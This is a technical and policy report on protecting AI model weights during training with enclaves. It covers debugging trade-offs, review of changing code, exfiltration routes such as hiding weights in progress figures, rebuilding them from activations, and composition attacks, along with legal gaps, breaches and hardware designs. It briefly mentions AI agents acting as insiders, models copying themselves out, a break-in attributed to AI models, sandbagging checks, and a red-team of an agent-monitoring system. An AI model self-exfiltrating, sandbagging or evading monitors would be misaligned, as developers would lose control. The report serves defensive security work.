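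Some useful measurements would still be lost. EROICA, which the cloud company Alibaba uses on about 100,000 GPUs, summarises each function with three numbers: its share of the time that holds up training, its average hardware use, and how much that use varies. The training program can measure the first by itself. The other two need hardware readings, which Alibaba collects through a privileged program outside the customer's software. In one job on 3,400 GPUs, 40 GPUs were waiting on slow communication, and the hardware readings showed which one had the broken network card. An enclave that blocked those readings would have hidden the difference between that GPU and the other 39.

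Many enclaves have a debug mode, which lets someone outside inspect the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in this mode, they can probably also be decrypted outside the enclave, so the key service should not release the real key to any enclave in debug mode.

### How often the code changes

Training code changes during the run, unlike a generic serving program. Wan and colleagues explain that developers start with a basic version, make it faster as they learn how it behaves at full scale, and add features for later stages of training. The table shows how ByteDance resolved incidents in two runs on 9,600 GPUs.

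| What resolved the incident | Three-month run | One-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic replacement of a faulty machine | 128 | 71 |
| Removal of machines singled out by their stack traces | 15 | 9 |
| Return to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Planned change to code or data | 20 | 31 |

Planned changes and rollbacks to old code together happened about once every three days in the longer run and three times every two days in the shorter one. The shorter run trained a mixture-of-experts model, which needed more custom code.

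ByteDance can apply a change in about a minute because it keeps the machines and their software in place. It makes urgent fixes immediately and holds the others until the next failure, for at most 24 hours. In a sealed run, each new version would have to be reviewed, signed and added to the approved list before any machine could receive the keys to run it. The developer would also have to keep the previous version approved in case the new one failed, even though an old version with a known flaw is a security risk.

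New code also introduces accidental weaknesses. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, engineers' own code caused 41 of 62 crashes from invalid memory access. Such bugs can sometimes let an attacker take control of the program, which in a sealed run can read the weights.

### Why approved code can still leak

Attestation cannot show that an approved program is harmless, so reviewers have to read a large program that keeps changing and catch every line that could copy out the weights.

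A dangerous line of code may look ordinary. Guan and colleagues describe a job on 128 GPUs that froze because of a line meant to print a value for debugging. The value belonged to an array spread across the machines, so printing it made the program try to gather data from all of them. The engineers found the bug only after they gave EROICA's output and the code to an AI coding tool. A similar line that referred to the weights could gather them in one place.

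In serving, the model's owner, the cloud company and the users all have a reason to inspect the program because they don't trust one another. In training, the same company usually writes, reviews, signs and runs the code. If sealing is meant to keep the weights from that company's staff, it has to keep them from the people who approve the program. Even an honest engineer can unknowingly submit malicious code if an attacker has taken over the engineer's computer. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously within the data centre.

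NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a locked-down system for federated learning that has the same limitation. Nobody can log in to the protected machine, and it runs only code that reviewers approved in advance. But the design depends on fully trusting whoever builds the software image, and the project's administrator can download the finished model. The design also leaves the program's log unencrypted on the host to help with debugging, so any weights the program wrote to the log would be readable.

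Reviewers also have to consider how approved operations could be misused in combination, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, one operation might gather a full layer of weights into a temporary area of memory, as sharded training requires, and another might send the contents of a temporary area out as a progress report. Neither leaks weights when used as intended, but an attacker who controls the host and can choose the order of operations and the memory addresses could run one after the other and send out the layer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the hardware check the sequence of operations, but they list whether this is feasible for training and interpretability as an open question.

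### Fixed summaries

The most practical way to handle routine debugging is to let the program send out only summaries whose contents the reviewers have fixed in advance. EROICA reduces about 3 gigabytes of profiling data per GPU to 30 kilobytes. It found the cause of 78 of 80 serious slowdowns that Alibaba's earlier tools had failed to explain.

Alibaba's situation resembles a sealed run in that its engineers often cannot see customers' code. But EROICA looks for slow functions, while an engineer investigating a sudden jump in the loss may need to look at the numbers themselves. Alibaba's customers could also read and change their own code once they knew where the problem was.

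The choice of what to summarise has to be fixed as well. Suppose staff can ask for the norm of any group of weights. A group containing only one weight would give away its size. Even if the program rejected small groups, someone could ask for the norm *a* of a large group and then the norm *b* of the same group without one weight *w*. If the answers are precise enough,

*w*² = *a*² − *b*²

A safer program would report norms only for whole tables, at set times and with few digits. It could also replace the function names in a profile with numbers from an approved list, since free text gives an attacker more room to hide data. This would also shrink EROICA's 30-kilobyte summaries, which are mostly function names.

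### A slow output channel

A malicious program can disguise weights as a legitimate summary. For example, it could replace the last digits of every progress figure, which nobody reads closely, with pieces of the weights. A limit on outbound data would still slow the theft.

The basic progress figures for pretraining use about 200 bytes a second. If a program hid stolen data in half of those bytes, it could send out about 780 megabytes in 90 days, or 0.6 percent of a trillion-weight model compressed sixteenfold. Sending the whole compressed model would take about 40 years.

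A 32-byte decryption key is much smaller and would take a third of a second to send at 100 bytes a second. The thief could then use it to decrypt checkpoints stolen from ordinary storage. The training program must therefore never have access to the checkpoint keys. A small separate program or circuit should do the encryption, and engineers should rarely need to change it.

A slow channel also delays honest work. At a kilobyte a second, stack traces from 10,000 GPUs would take nearly three hours to send out, and EROICA's summaries about three and a half days. It would be better to compare the machines inside the protected zone and send out only the conclusion. This should be easy, because EROICA's comparison of 10,000 GPUs needs only about 300 megabytes of data and a single processor core. But staff could not then search the data for patterns that the program was not designed to find.

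### Small models and dummy weights

Engineers can also reproduce a fault outside the sealed run, using a smaller model or the same program with meaningless weights. They can then use every debugging tool, including memory dumps.

This works for many programming errors, but Wan and colleagues report that small tests miss some bugs and that settings chosen in small tests are often inefficient in large runs. A new feature for training on longer inputs caused several failures when ByteDance first used it in a run that was already under way.

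Before EROICA, Alibaba's engineers needed separate experiments to diagnose 63 percent of performance problems, often using similar open models because the customer's code was secret. Reproducing a problem took days to months, and they never reproduced 7.4 percent of the problems.

Tests with dummy weights can also miss some problems. Some faulty chips make mistakes only with particular numbers, so a test with different numbers may not trigger them. A jump in the loss may depend on what the model has already learned. In these cases, the test has to use the real weights inside the enclaves and report only which machine, layer or batch caused the problem.

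### Tools for interpretability research

Researchers who study how a model works need more than progress figures. They often record activations, the temporary values that pass from one layer to the next. Thiergart and colleagues would have them do this work inside the Weight Enclaves, where they can run only approved code.

Activations can give away the weights. In many layers, the model calculates an output *y* by multiplying an input *x* by a table of weights *W*. Suppose the table has 16,000 rows and 16,000 columns. A researcher who records the inputs and outputs for 16,000 sufficiently different tokens can arrange them as two large tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

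*W* = *Y* × *X*⁻¹

Rounding would introduce some error. At two bytes per number, the recordings take up about a gigabyte, twice the size of the table. An attacker would save no bandwidth this way, but the transfer would look like ordinary research data.

The developer could instead provide an approved query tool that does calculations inside the enclave and returns short results. Researchers could use it to find which inputs most strongly activate a certain part of the model, or how the model's output changes when they switch that part off. Limits on the number of queries and the precision of the results would make it very slow to extract a whole model.

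Such a tool suits established methods better than new ones. A researcher inventing a method may need to change the code many times a day, and each new version could contain a leak. The SL5 draft allows fast experiments with unreviewed code outside the Weight Enclaves, so the researcher could develop the method on a less sensitive model first. The researcher would not know whether it works on the protected model until the reviewed version had run.

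### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve each change makes it harder for one dishonest employee to leak the weights and gives reviewers a second chance to notice a mistake. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft suggests rotating the approvers to make it harder for two of them to conspire.

Frequent changes weaken this protection. Suppose a reviewer misses a well-hidden leak one time in ten, and two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Both would miss it one time in a hundred. If an attacker could try again with each of the 31 planned changes in ByteDance's one-month run, the chance of at least one success would be

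1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

The calculation assumes that earlier attempts look like honest mistakes and do not expose the attacker. It also assumes that reviewers make errors independently, but colleagues with the same training may overlook the same trick. A serving program that needs only one audit would give the attacker a single 1 percent chance.

Approval by an outside organisation would be stronger, because the developer's staff could not approve their own leak. But the reviewers would need to see the developer's training code, which is itself a valuable secret, and to be available whenever a fix was urgent.

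Developers can reduce the number of reviews by approving a range of settings in advance. When the loss jumps, engineers often skip the faulty batch or change a setting such as the step size. If the original program allows those changes within limits, they can make them without submitting new code. NVIDIA's federated system similarly starts each job from a predefined configuration.

### Emergency access

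Some developers will want a way to unlock the run if every other method fails. They could require several people to approve each unlock and keep a permanent log of them. These safeguards would discourage misuse, but the weights could still be exported. Anyone with access to them in readable form could have made a copy, and sealing the run again would not erase it. A copy made on day 80 of a 90-day run would contain the results of almost nine-tenths of the training.

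A developer who wants to preserve the seal could restart from an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that preceded the fault. Repeating one day of a 90-day run adds about 1 percent to its length, which may be acceptable if it avoids emergency access. Restarting this way would not help if the fault was in the program and nobody could find it.

### The cost to research speed

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes the argument that strong security would slow AI research too much. If fewer employees can reach a model, fewer can help solve its problems, and annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor. Brundage agrees that a company could not accept a measure that slowed its work by, say, 50 percent while its rivals were only a few months behind.

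Brundage nevertheless thinks the burden of protecting weights is bearable for companies, because almost no uses of a model, even by researchers, require direct access to them. Staff could run and fine-tune models through secure internal interfaces, and the data centre's cables could carry only approved types of query. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights. Companies and governments could share the cost of developing these tools, and developers would reserve the strictest controls for the models that most need them.

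This argument is convincing for people who use a model or fine-tune it in standard ways. It is weaker for the engineers who keep a large training run going, because their work involves changing the program that handles the weights. Brundage gives no measurements of the slowdown, and no developer appears to have published any for a sealed run.

ByteDance's figures allow a rough estimate of one part of the cost. Code changes during the one-month run raised its computing efficiency to 1.58 times the starting level. If the improvement came evenly over 30 days, delaying every change would have had the following effect:

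| Delay for each improvement | Training work lost over 30 days |
|---|---|
| One day | 1.5% |
| One week | 9% |
| No changes allowed | 22% |

These figures leave out urgent fixes, which may stop the whole run until they are reviewed. If 10 of the 31 planned changes had been urgent and each had needed an eight-hour review, the run would have stopped for 80 hours, or 11 percent of the month. Keeping reviewers on call at all hours would reduce that loss but would also pressure them to approve code quickly while thousands of accelerators were idle.

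## Whether weights are most exposed before release

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, judge that a model used only by its developer is probably no easier for outside attackers to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The evidence mostly supports this. Dishonest insiders, however, have better opportunities before release, because engineers handle readable weights and keep changing the surrounding code throughout training. A model is also probably worth most to a thief in the weeks before its launch.

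### Exposure from the first training step to retirement

The table follows a large commercial model through its lifecycle. "E" marks entries based on public evidence, often combined from several companies' models, and "I" marks entries that are inferred.

| Stage | Copies in use | Sites | People and programs with access | Outside connections | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | One to about 20, plus checkpoints (E) | One, or a few linked data centres (E) | Training engineers; code that changes often (E) | None needed (E) | Almost none (I) |
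| End of pretraining | The same, plus copies for evaluation (E) | One, or a few linked data centres (E) | Training engineers; evaluation staff and their tests (E) | None needed (E) | High (I) |
| Reinforcement learning | Dozens (I) | Often several, sometimes run by another company (E) | Engineers; conversion software; suppliers' staff (I) | Tools may use the internet (E) | High and rising (I) |
| Internal use | A few to dozens (I) | Few (I) | An undisclosed number of staff; AI agents with broad permissions (E) | Agents' tools; links to offices (I) | Highest (I) |
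| Public service | Hundreds or more (I) | Several clouds and regions (I) | Serving engineers; cloud companies' staff (E) | Constant traffic with users (E) | High at first, then falling (I) |
| Retirement | A few in archives (I) | One or two (I) | Storage administrators (I) | None needed (I) | Low for most thieves (I) |

Serving the public 3 terabytes of text a day, as in Brown and colleagues' example, would take roughly 870 copies of the model, and more at busy times. This estimate assumes about four bytes per token, which gives nearly 9 million tokens a second, and that each copy produces 10,000 tokens a second.

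There is better evidence that weights lose value after launch. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A thief therefore gains little from stealing a model that has been on sale for a year, although its weights might still reveal something about how the developer builds its models.

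### How long developers use models before release

Delaney and colleagues collected several dates from the companies' own documents, and other researchers have found signs of internal use for some recent models.

| Model | Known period before release | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | About 6 months | Internal use and safety testing |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | At least 3 weeks | Testing by the outside evaluator METR; internal use may have been longer |
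| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 6 weeks | Internal use before the public announcement |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) | Unknown | Apparent internal use |

The last row comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). No comparable figure appears to be public for Google DeepMind. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, so the model's weights were valuable for even longer than the table suggests.

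Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4. If open models catch up four months after a release, a thief who takes a model at launch has a four-month lead. Stealing it six weeks earlier would extend that lead to about five and a half months, and six months earlier to ten. At the current pace, an early theft adds perhaps a third to how long the stolen model is better than anything the thief could download.

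Some models have no clear release date. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At the time, it did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and about two months later described unwanted behaviour it had seen during the model's limited internal use. For models like these, the period before general release could last months or never end.

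### Why the best models may stay internal

Such cases would become more common if developers close to automating AI research gain more from using their best models than from selling them, as the SL5 draft assumes. Thiergart and colleagues note in support that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. A state could speed up its own research by stealing such a model, or might try to sabotage the model if it could not steal it.

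Both forecasts come from companies that sell AI, but there is already some evidence for the argument. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interview participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

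One interview participant expected developers to train a large base model, keep it private and sell smaller models trained on its answers. The company would then never deploy its most valuable weights publicly, and a design that sealed only the machines used for public inference would not protect them. But few people were interviewed, and some of them thought the need for revenue would push companies towards release.

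The argument that weights are most exposed before release is about their value, not how easy they are to steal. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same rules to training and inference, rather than treating training as the more dangerous stage. The rules cover a model once it passes a capability threshold, whether or not it is on sale.

### What insiders can reach before release

A company's staff may use a new model widely before anyone else can. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers use such models for AI research, engineering, evaluations, producing training data and maintaining the systems that run other models. They recommend that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior those employees are.

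Staff who use a model through an internal interface see only its answers, not its weights. The people who can access the weights are mainly those who train, convert, evaluate and debug the model.

AI agents make this distinction less reliable. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and even model weights. Anthropic says in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it came to use the model broadly, often with more freedom and less frequent human supervision than earlier models. An attacker who took control of such an agent, or an agent that misbehaved by itself, might reach files that most employees cannot. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

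Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of unreleased models, which lack the usual safety restrictions. Researchers use them to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. Anyone who stole one would not have to remove the safety training.

Widely used security standards give developers little help at this stage. The Foundation for American Innovation compared them with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and found that the standards assume most of the important traffic enters or leaves the building, where equipment can inspect it. In training, the heaviest traffic runs between accelerators, where there are no equivalent inspection points, and monitoring tools made for offices may not keep up with it. The standards also do not list weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. A developer can write its own rules for protecting them, but its customers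 and insurers have no established standard to check those rules against.

### Why a public service faces more attackers

Far more copies of a model are in use after release than before, and for longer. A crude measure of exposure is the number of copies multiplied by the number of days each is in use. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 90 days with 15 replicas, runs reinforcement learning for 30 days with 41 copies, and uses 10 copies internally for six weeks. That makes 3,000 copy-days before release. A public service with 870 copies would add about 318,000 in its first year, over a hundred times as many.

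If every copy had the same chance of theft each day, 99 percent of the risk would come after release. For the two periods to be equally risky, a copy in training would have to be about a hundred times as easy to steal as a copy in service. Counting copies exaggerates the difference, because copies in the same building share weaknesses and a thief needs only one. If a model is trained at one site for 162 days and served from, say, 20 sites for a year, the serving period has about 45 times as much exposure, measured in site-days. Old checkpoints would narrow the gap further if nobody deleted them.

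It seems unlikely that weights are a hundred times more exposed to outside hackers during training than during serving, since a guarded building with no public connection should be harder to break into than a worldwide service. But a difference that large is quite possible when the threat is an engineer whose job includes reading checkpoints. That engineer may be able to copy the weights during training without defeating any security, while a sealed serving machine would block everyone's access to them.

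Users of a public service can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six AI companies based in China distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Sealing does not prevent distillation, because the attacker needs only the answers. Unreleased weights may be a more attractive target, since a rival cannot distil a model it cannot query.

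If the serving machines are sealed so that they can no longer reveal the weights, but readable checkpoints remain in the developer's storage, a capable attacker will go after the checkpoints. Training would then be the weaker stage, even if it had been the stronger one before.

### What developers promise

Published commitments deal more with what a model might do inside the company than with who might steal it during training. Delaney and colleagues cite passages from three developers' safety frameworks:

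- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of February 2026, has a capability threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.
- Google DeepMind, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, describes possible safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that hold up against malicious people inside or outside the company and against misaligned models.

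None of these passages sets a separate standard for weights in training. OpenAI's passage comes closest to addressing theft by staff because it mentions internal attackers, but it does not specify who may read a checkpoint.

In an older post, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic more explicitly called for two-person control over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this rule, any employee who needs access to a critical system must give a colleague a business reason, and the access expires after a limited time. Anthropic said it was putting the rule into practice. The rule covers training and deployment alike, but it limits who can read the weights instead of making them unreadable. Anthropic's more detailed hardware plans, for trusted virtual machines, concern inference.

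In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies also promised to assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Before its staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review that included checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. Such a review can stop a company from giving a dangerous model too much freedom, but it does not protect the weights from theft.

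### Laws that cover unreleased weights

Laws in California and New York both explicitly mention unreleased weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

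The two laws require a developer to follow the protection plan it publishes, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws set no minimum standard for that plan. A developer could comply by describing ordinary access controls and would not have to use enclaves.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to weights or theft of them only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, that part of the law would not require a report.

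The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about insiders, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The code counts use by the developer itself, so Delaney and colleagues think it arguably covers internal models.

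The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, is less clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the Act probably applies once a company puts a system into service for its own use. However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that helps staff write product code would not qualify, but a company might claim the exemption for a model used only for AI research, the kind Thiergart and colleagues most want to protect. The "into service" condition is also harder to apply to a model still in pretraining, because nobody has used it yet.

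### Known incidents

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased model's weights. The closest known case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, the company that ran the samplers for Cursor's Composer 2.

In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, intruders used stolen internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. The second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. According to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), the intruders went through the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October and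 ran their own program there, which gave them more customer data.

"Incomplete models" could mean partly trained models or only parts of the files. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes the phrase to mean unfinished model weights. Fireworks has not publicly identified the models or their owners. It is working with Cursor, among other customers, on the incident, but that does not show that anyone took Composer's weights.

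The intruders may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks connected the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victims to pay for the computing. Google's security researchers have seen such attacks run up more than $100,000 in charges in one day. If the intruders wanted access to resell and came across unfinished weights by accident, an attacker searching for weights might have taken more.

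Both breaches bypassed any protection on the customers' premises. A developer could guard its training cluster well and still lose an unreleased model through a supplier's stolen password or the supplier's cloud provider. At least in this case, the development side was weaker than the inference side. 杨 reports that Fireworks found no sign that the intruders had obtained users' prompts or the models' answers, and that it has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection for the network and storage.

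The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is less relevant. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the break-in to OpenAI's own models, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions access to internal datasets and credentials but not the theft of unreleased weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft at a frontier developer is weak evidence that none has happened. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents when it was written. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone. State-sponsored hackers have also stayed hidden in important American networks for months or years. In that time, hackers could copy a model,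 and its developer could release and retire it before discovering the theft.

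## Designs for sealed training and what each leaves open

A serving enclave protects a model's weights only once the developer has sealed them, and a thief may have copied them before then. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to address this for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, though they leave both outside their own design. The developer can train on well-guarded ordinary machines, encrypt the finished weights for serving and destroy the readable originals. Alternatively, the developer can train inside an enclave that passes the weights to the serving enclaves without exposing them.

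### Destroying the readable weights after training

Sealing a copy of the weights after training and destroying the originals needs no new hardware. During the run, engineers can keep using their debugging tools and change the code when they like, and encryption doesn't slow training. But the weights can be exported until the run ends. If pretraining takes 90 days and reinforcement learning takes 30, the weights are readable for at least part of each of those 120 days.

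The developer also has to find every readable copy, because a thief needs only one. Copies may remain in:

- checkpoints on local disks, in shared storage and in archives
- the memory of hosts, samplers and evaluation machines
- converted files, including the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made for samplers
- automatic backups and failed drives waiting for repair
- suppliers' machines, if another company ran the samplers

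At Meta's rate of saving, a 90-day run puts about 3,900 copies on shared storage alone. Suppose staff have a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each copy, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is

0.999³⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A 99 percent chance of finding every copy would require an average miss rate of no more than about one in 390,000. In practice, mistakes tend to come in groups, since one forgotten backup system could hold hundreds of checkpoints. A routine that deletes old checkpoints during the run would leave far fewer checkpoints to find at the end.

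Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, and solid-state drives can also keep data in spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach. The developer can avoid this problem by encrypting every checkpoint from the start and destroying the keys afterwards. Staff then need to look only for unencrypted copies.

Secret copies are harder to deal with, because an engineer who took the weights on day 80 will not hand them over for destruction. Attestation can confirm which program a machine is running, but no comparable check can confirm that a disk in someone's home is blank.

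Destroying the readable weights also has a drawback for the developer, who loses the backup of last resort and the starting point for later versions of the model. Any further training then has to take place inside an enclave. Unless the developer never intends to change the model again, destruction only postpones the need for enclave training.

### Graphcore's ITX

When a model is trained inside an enclave, no readable copy leaves the hardware, so there is no need to search for copies. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this on Graphcore's chips. The design, called ITX, includes the checkpoint encryption described earlier.

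ITX does not trust the host computer. With a GPU, software on the host decides what the GPU does next, so a corrupted host can interfere with the calculation. A Graphcore chip instead runs a program that the compiler has laid out completely in advance, including every transfer of data within the chip and to the host. A training run works as follows:

1. The developer compiles the program on an isolated computer and encrypts it. The compiler also writes a manifest, which lists the program's fingerprint, the keys it will need and who may receive the finished model.
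2. The chip's control unit signs an attestation that covers the manifest. The developer and any owners of training data check it and send their keys in encrypted form.
3. The chip decrypts the program, checks its fingerprint and starts training. The developer and data owners can then go offline.
4. At the end, the chip encrypts the model with a key that only the receivers named in the manifest can obtain.

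If the host departs from the planned order of keys, decryption fails. An attacker who controls the host can therefore stop the run but not read the weights. The design also limits side channels. Only one job uses the chip at a time, and its memory reads always take the same time, so an observer can time a whole batch but not the model's individual layers.

Vaswani and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5 percent for ITX. Their largest test model took 1,123 seconds to train with ITX and 1,089 without, a difference of about 3 percent. Encryption accounted for only about 4 percent of the added time across their tests, or little more than a second for this model.

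The test ran one chip on a development board at below its normal speed. The prototype did not yet check the decrypted program's fingerprint, and it left the links between chips unencrypted, though Vaswani and colleagues said later chips could encrypt them. Each chip has only about 900 megabytes of memory, so holding the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model would take nearly 18,000 chips, and weights or gradients would cross the links between them.

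ITX also relies on the developer's training script and compiler. The developer supplies the initial weights and decides who may receive the finished model. If the manifest listed only serving enclaves as recipients, the chip would enforce that, but the developer could write a different manifest for the next run.

### Ascend-CC

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for Huawei's accelerators, argues that ITX is impractical for large models because it requires a special compiler and hardware changes, and because AI engineers lose the interactive tools they normally use. The Ascend-CC design works with the common AI software PyTorch and changes only the accelerator's firmware and supporting software.

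In this system, the host gives the accelerator a queue of tasks, each pointing to a small compiled routine, such as one that multiplies two tables. A malicious host could add a task that copies weights into the answer. Ascend-CC prevents this by checking the whole sequence:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and routines, and calculates an authentication code that covers the routines in their correct order.
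2. The host loads the encrypted model and queues the tasks. It sends the routines' memory addresses to the user, who returns codes covering both the addresses and the order.
3. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory.
4. The accelerator compares the codes with the tasks and routines it actually holds, and stops if anything differs.
5. If everything matches, the accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model. It then encrypts the answer and lets the host read only that.

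This defends against composition attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues consider it promising for SL5. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, by comparison, rely on an enclave on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code.

Dhar and colleagues tested only inference, on a single accelerator and with models of up to 13 billion weights. Sealing generally added less than 0.1 percent to the running time of models with at least 7 billion weights. It added up to 16 percent for a model with 125 million weights on very short inputs, because the fixed overhead made up a larger share of the running time when there was less computing to do.

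The Ascend-CC paper says developers could keep their existing training software, but training would demand more of the design. In the inference tests, the accelerator decrypts the weights once and sends out only answers, while in training it would also have to send out gradients and checkpoints. Ascend-CC encrypts data on four general-purpose processor cores at up to 6.1 gigabytes a second. Blackwell's encrypted links carried 156 gigabytes a second in Asad and Grunseid's test.

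Restarts would be another difficulty. The memory addresses can change whenever the host loads the model, so someone outside the accelerator has to approve them again. In a run with thousands of accelerators and several failures a day, software would have to approve the addresses, and the developer would have to protect that software as carefully as the key service.

In Ascend-CC, the model's owner shares the encryption key with the accelerator and can keep a readable copy of the weights. The design therefore hides the weights from the company that runs the machines, but not from the company that made the model.

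### Silo and fine-tuning on several GPUs

Silo is a private fine-tuning service that Workshop Labs built on Tinfoil's enclaves. Unlike ITX and Ascend-CC, it uses commercial GPUs and works with large open-weight models. *Introducing Tinfoil Containers* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes enclaves with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs in which customers can run their own programs, including training. Each container runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and its GPUs use NVIDIA's confidential computing.

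Verma and Drean say that Tinfoil and Workshop Labs measured the overhead of fine-tuning Kimi K2-Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, but they do not give the result. In their published training tests, which used much smaller models, throughput fell by 18 to 32 percent. The loss may be lower for Kimi, because in their inference tests on a single H200 the overhead fell from 8 percent for a model with 8 billion weights to 1 percent for one with 70 billion.

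Memory limits what one container can train. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights in a 4-bit format. Full training of that model takes up to 16 terabytes, so LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, is more practical at this scale. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin supports enclaves that span several machines, which Tinfoil expects to be particularly useful for training.

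Silo's main purpose is to protect customers. Anyone can download the original weights, so the secrets are the customer's data and whatever the model learns from it. The enclave is meant to keep these from the cloud company, Tinfoil and Workshop Labs. Rudolf Laine of Workshop Labs says the arrangement allows fast deployment of new server versions, which is good evidence that engineers can update software in enclaves without much trouble. But if Workshop Labs wanted to keep a secret model of its own from its staff, every deployment would be another chance to install a program that leaked the weights.

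The trusted software is also larger than in ITX or Ascend-CC, because the enclave contains the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The TDISP standard should let network cards and GPUs exchange data quickly in a sealed run, but it does not remove this weakness. Vaswani and colleagues noted in 2023 that TDISP supported only enclaves built around a virtual machine, which adds the operating system and device drivers to the trusted software. Companies can still shrink parts of the trusted software. Tinfoil says it replaced about a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of assembly code, moving the complexity into the build process, where it can be measured.

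### Allowing only checked routines

Thiergart and colleagues suggest another defence against composition attacks, which would not require chipmakers to change their products. The developer would first verify that a set of kernels, the routines that do an accelerator's calculations, could not leak weights individually or in combination. It would then allow accelerators to run only those kernels. Each would be a fused kernel, which does the work of several smaller ones.

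Fusing kernels into larger ones leaves fewer combinations to check. With 200 approved kernels, there are 40,000 ordered pairs and 8 million sequences of three, compared with 400 and 8,000 for 20 larger kernels. A mathematical proof could cover many combinations at once, but it too would be easier with fewer kernels.

Using fewer commands can also make an enclave faster. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of inference. With 181 separate commands, the step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When they recorded the commands as one sequence and replayed it, the step took 4 percent longer. Recording the commands does not by itself make the enclave secure, because a corrupted host could record a different sequence.

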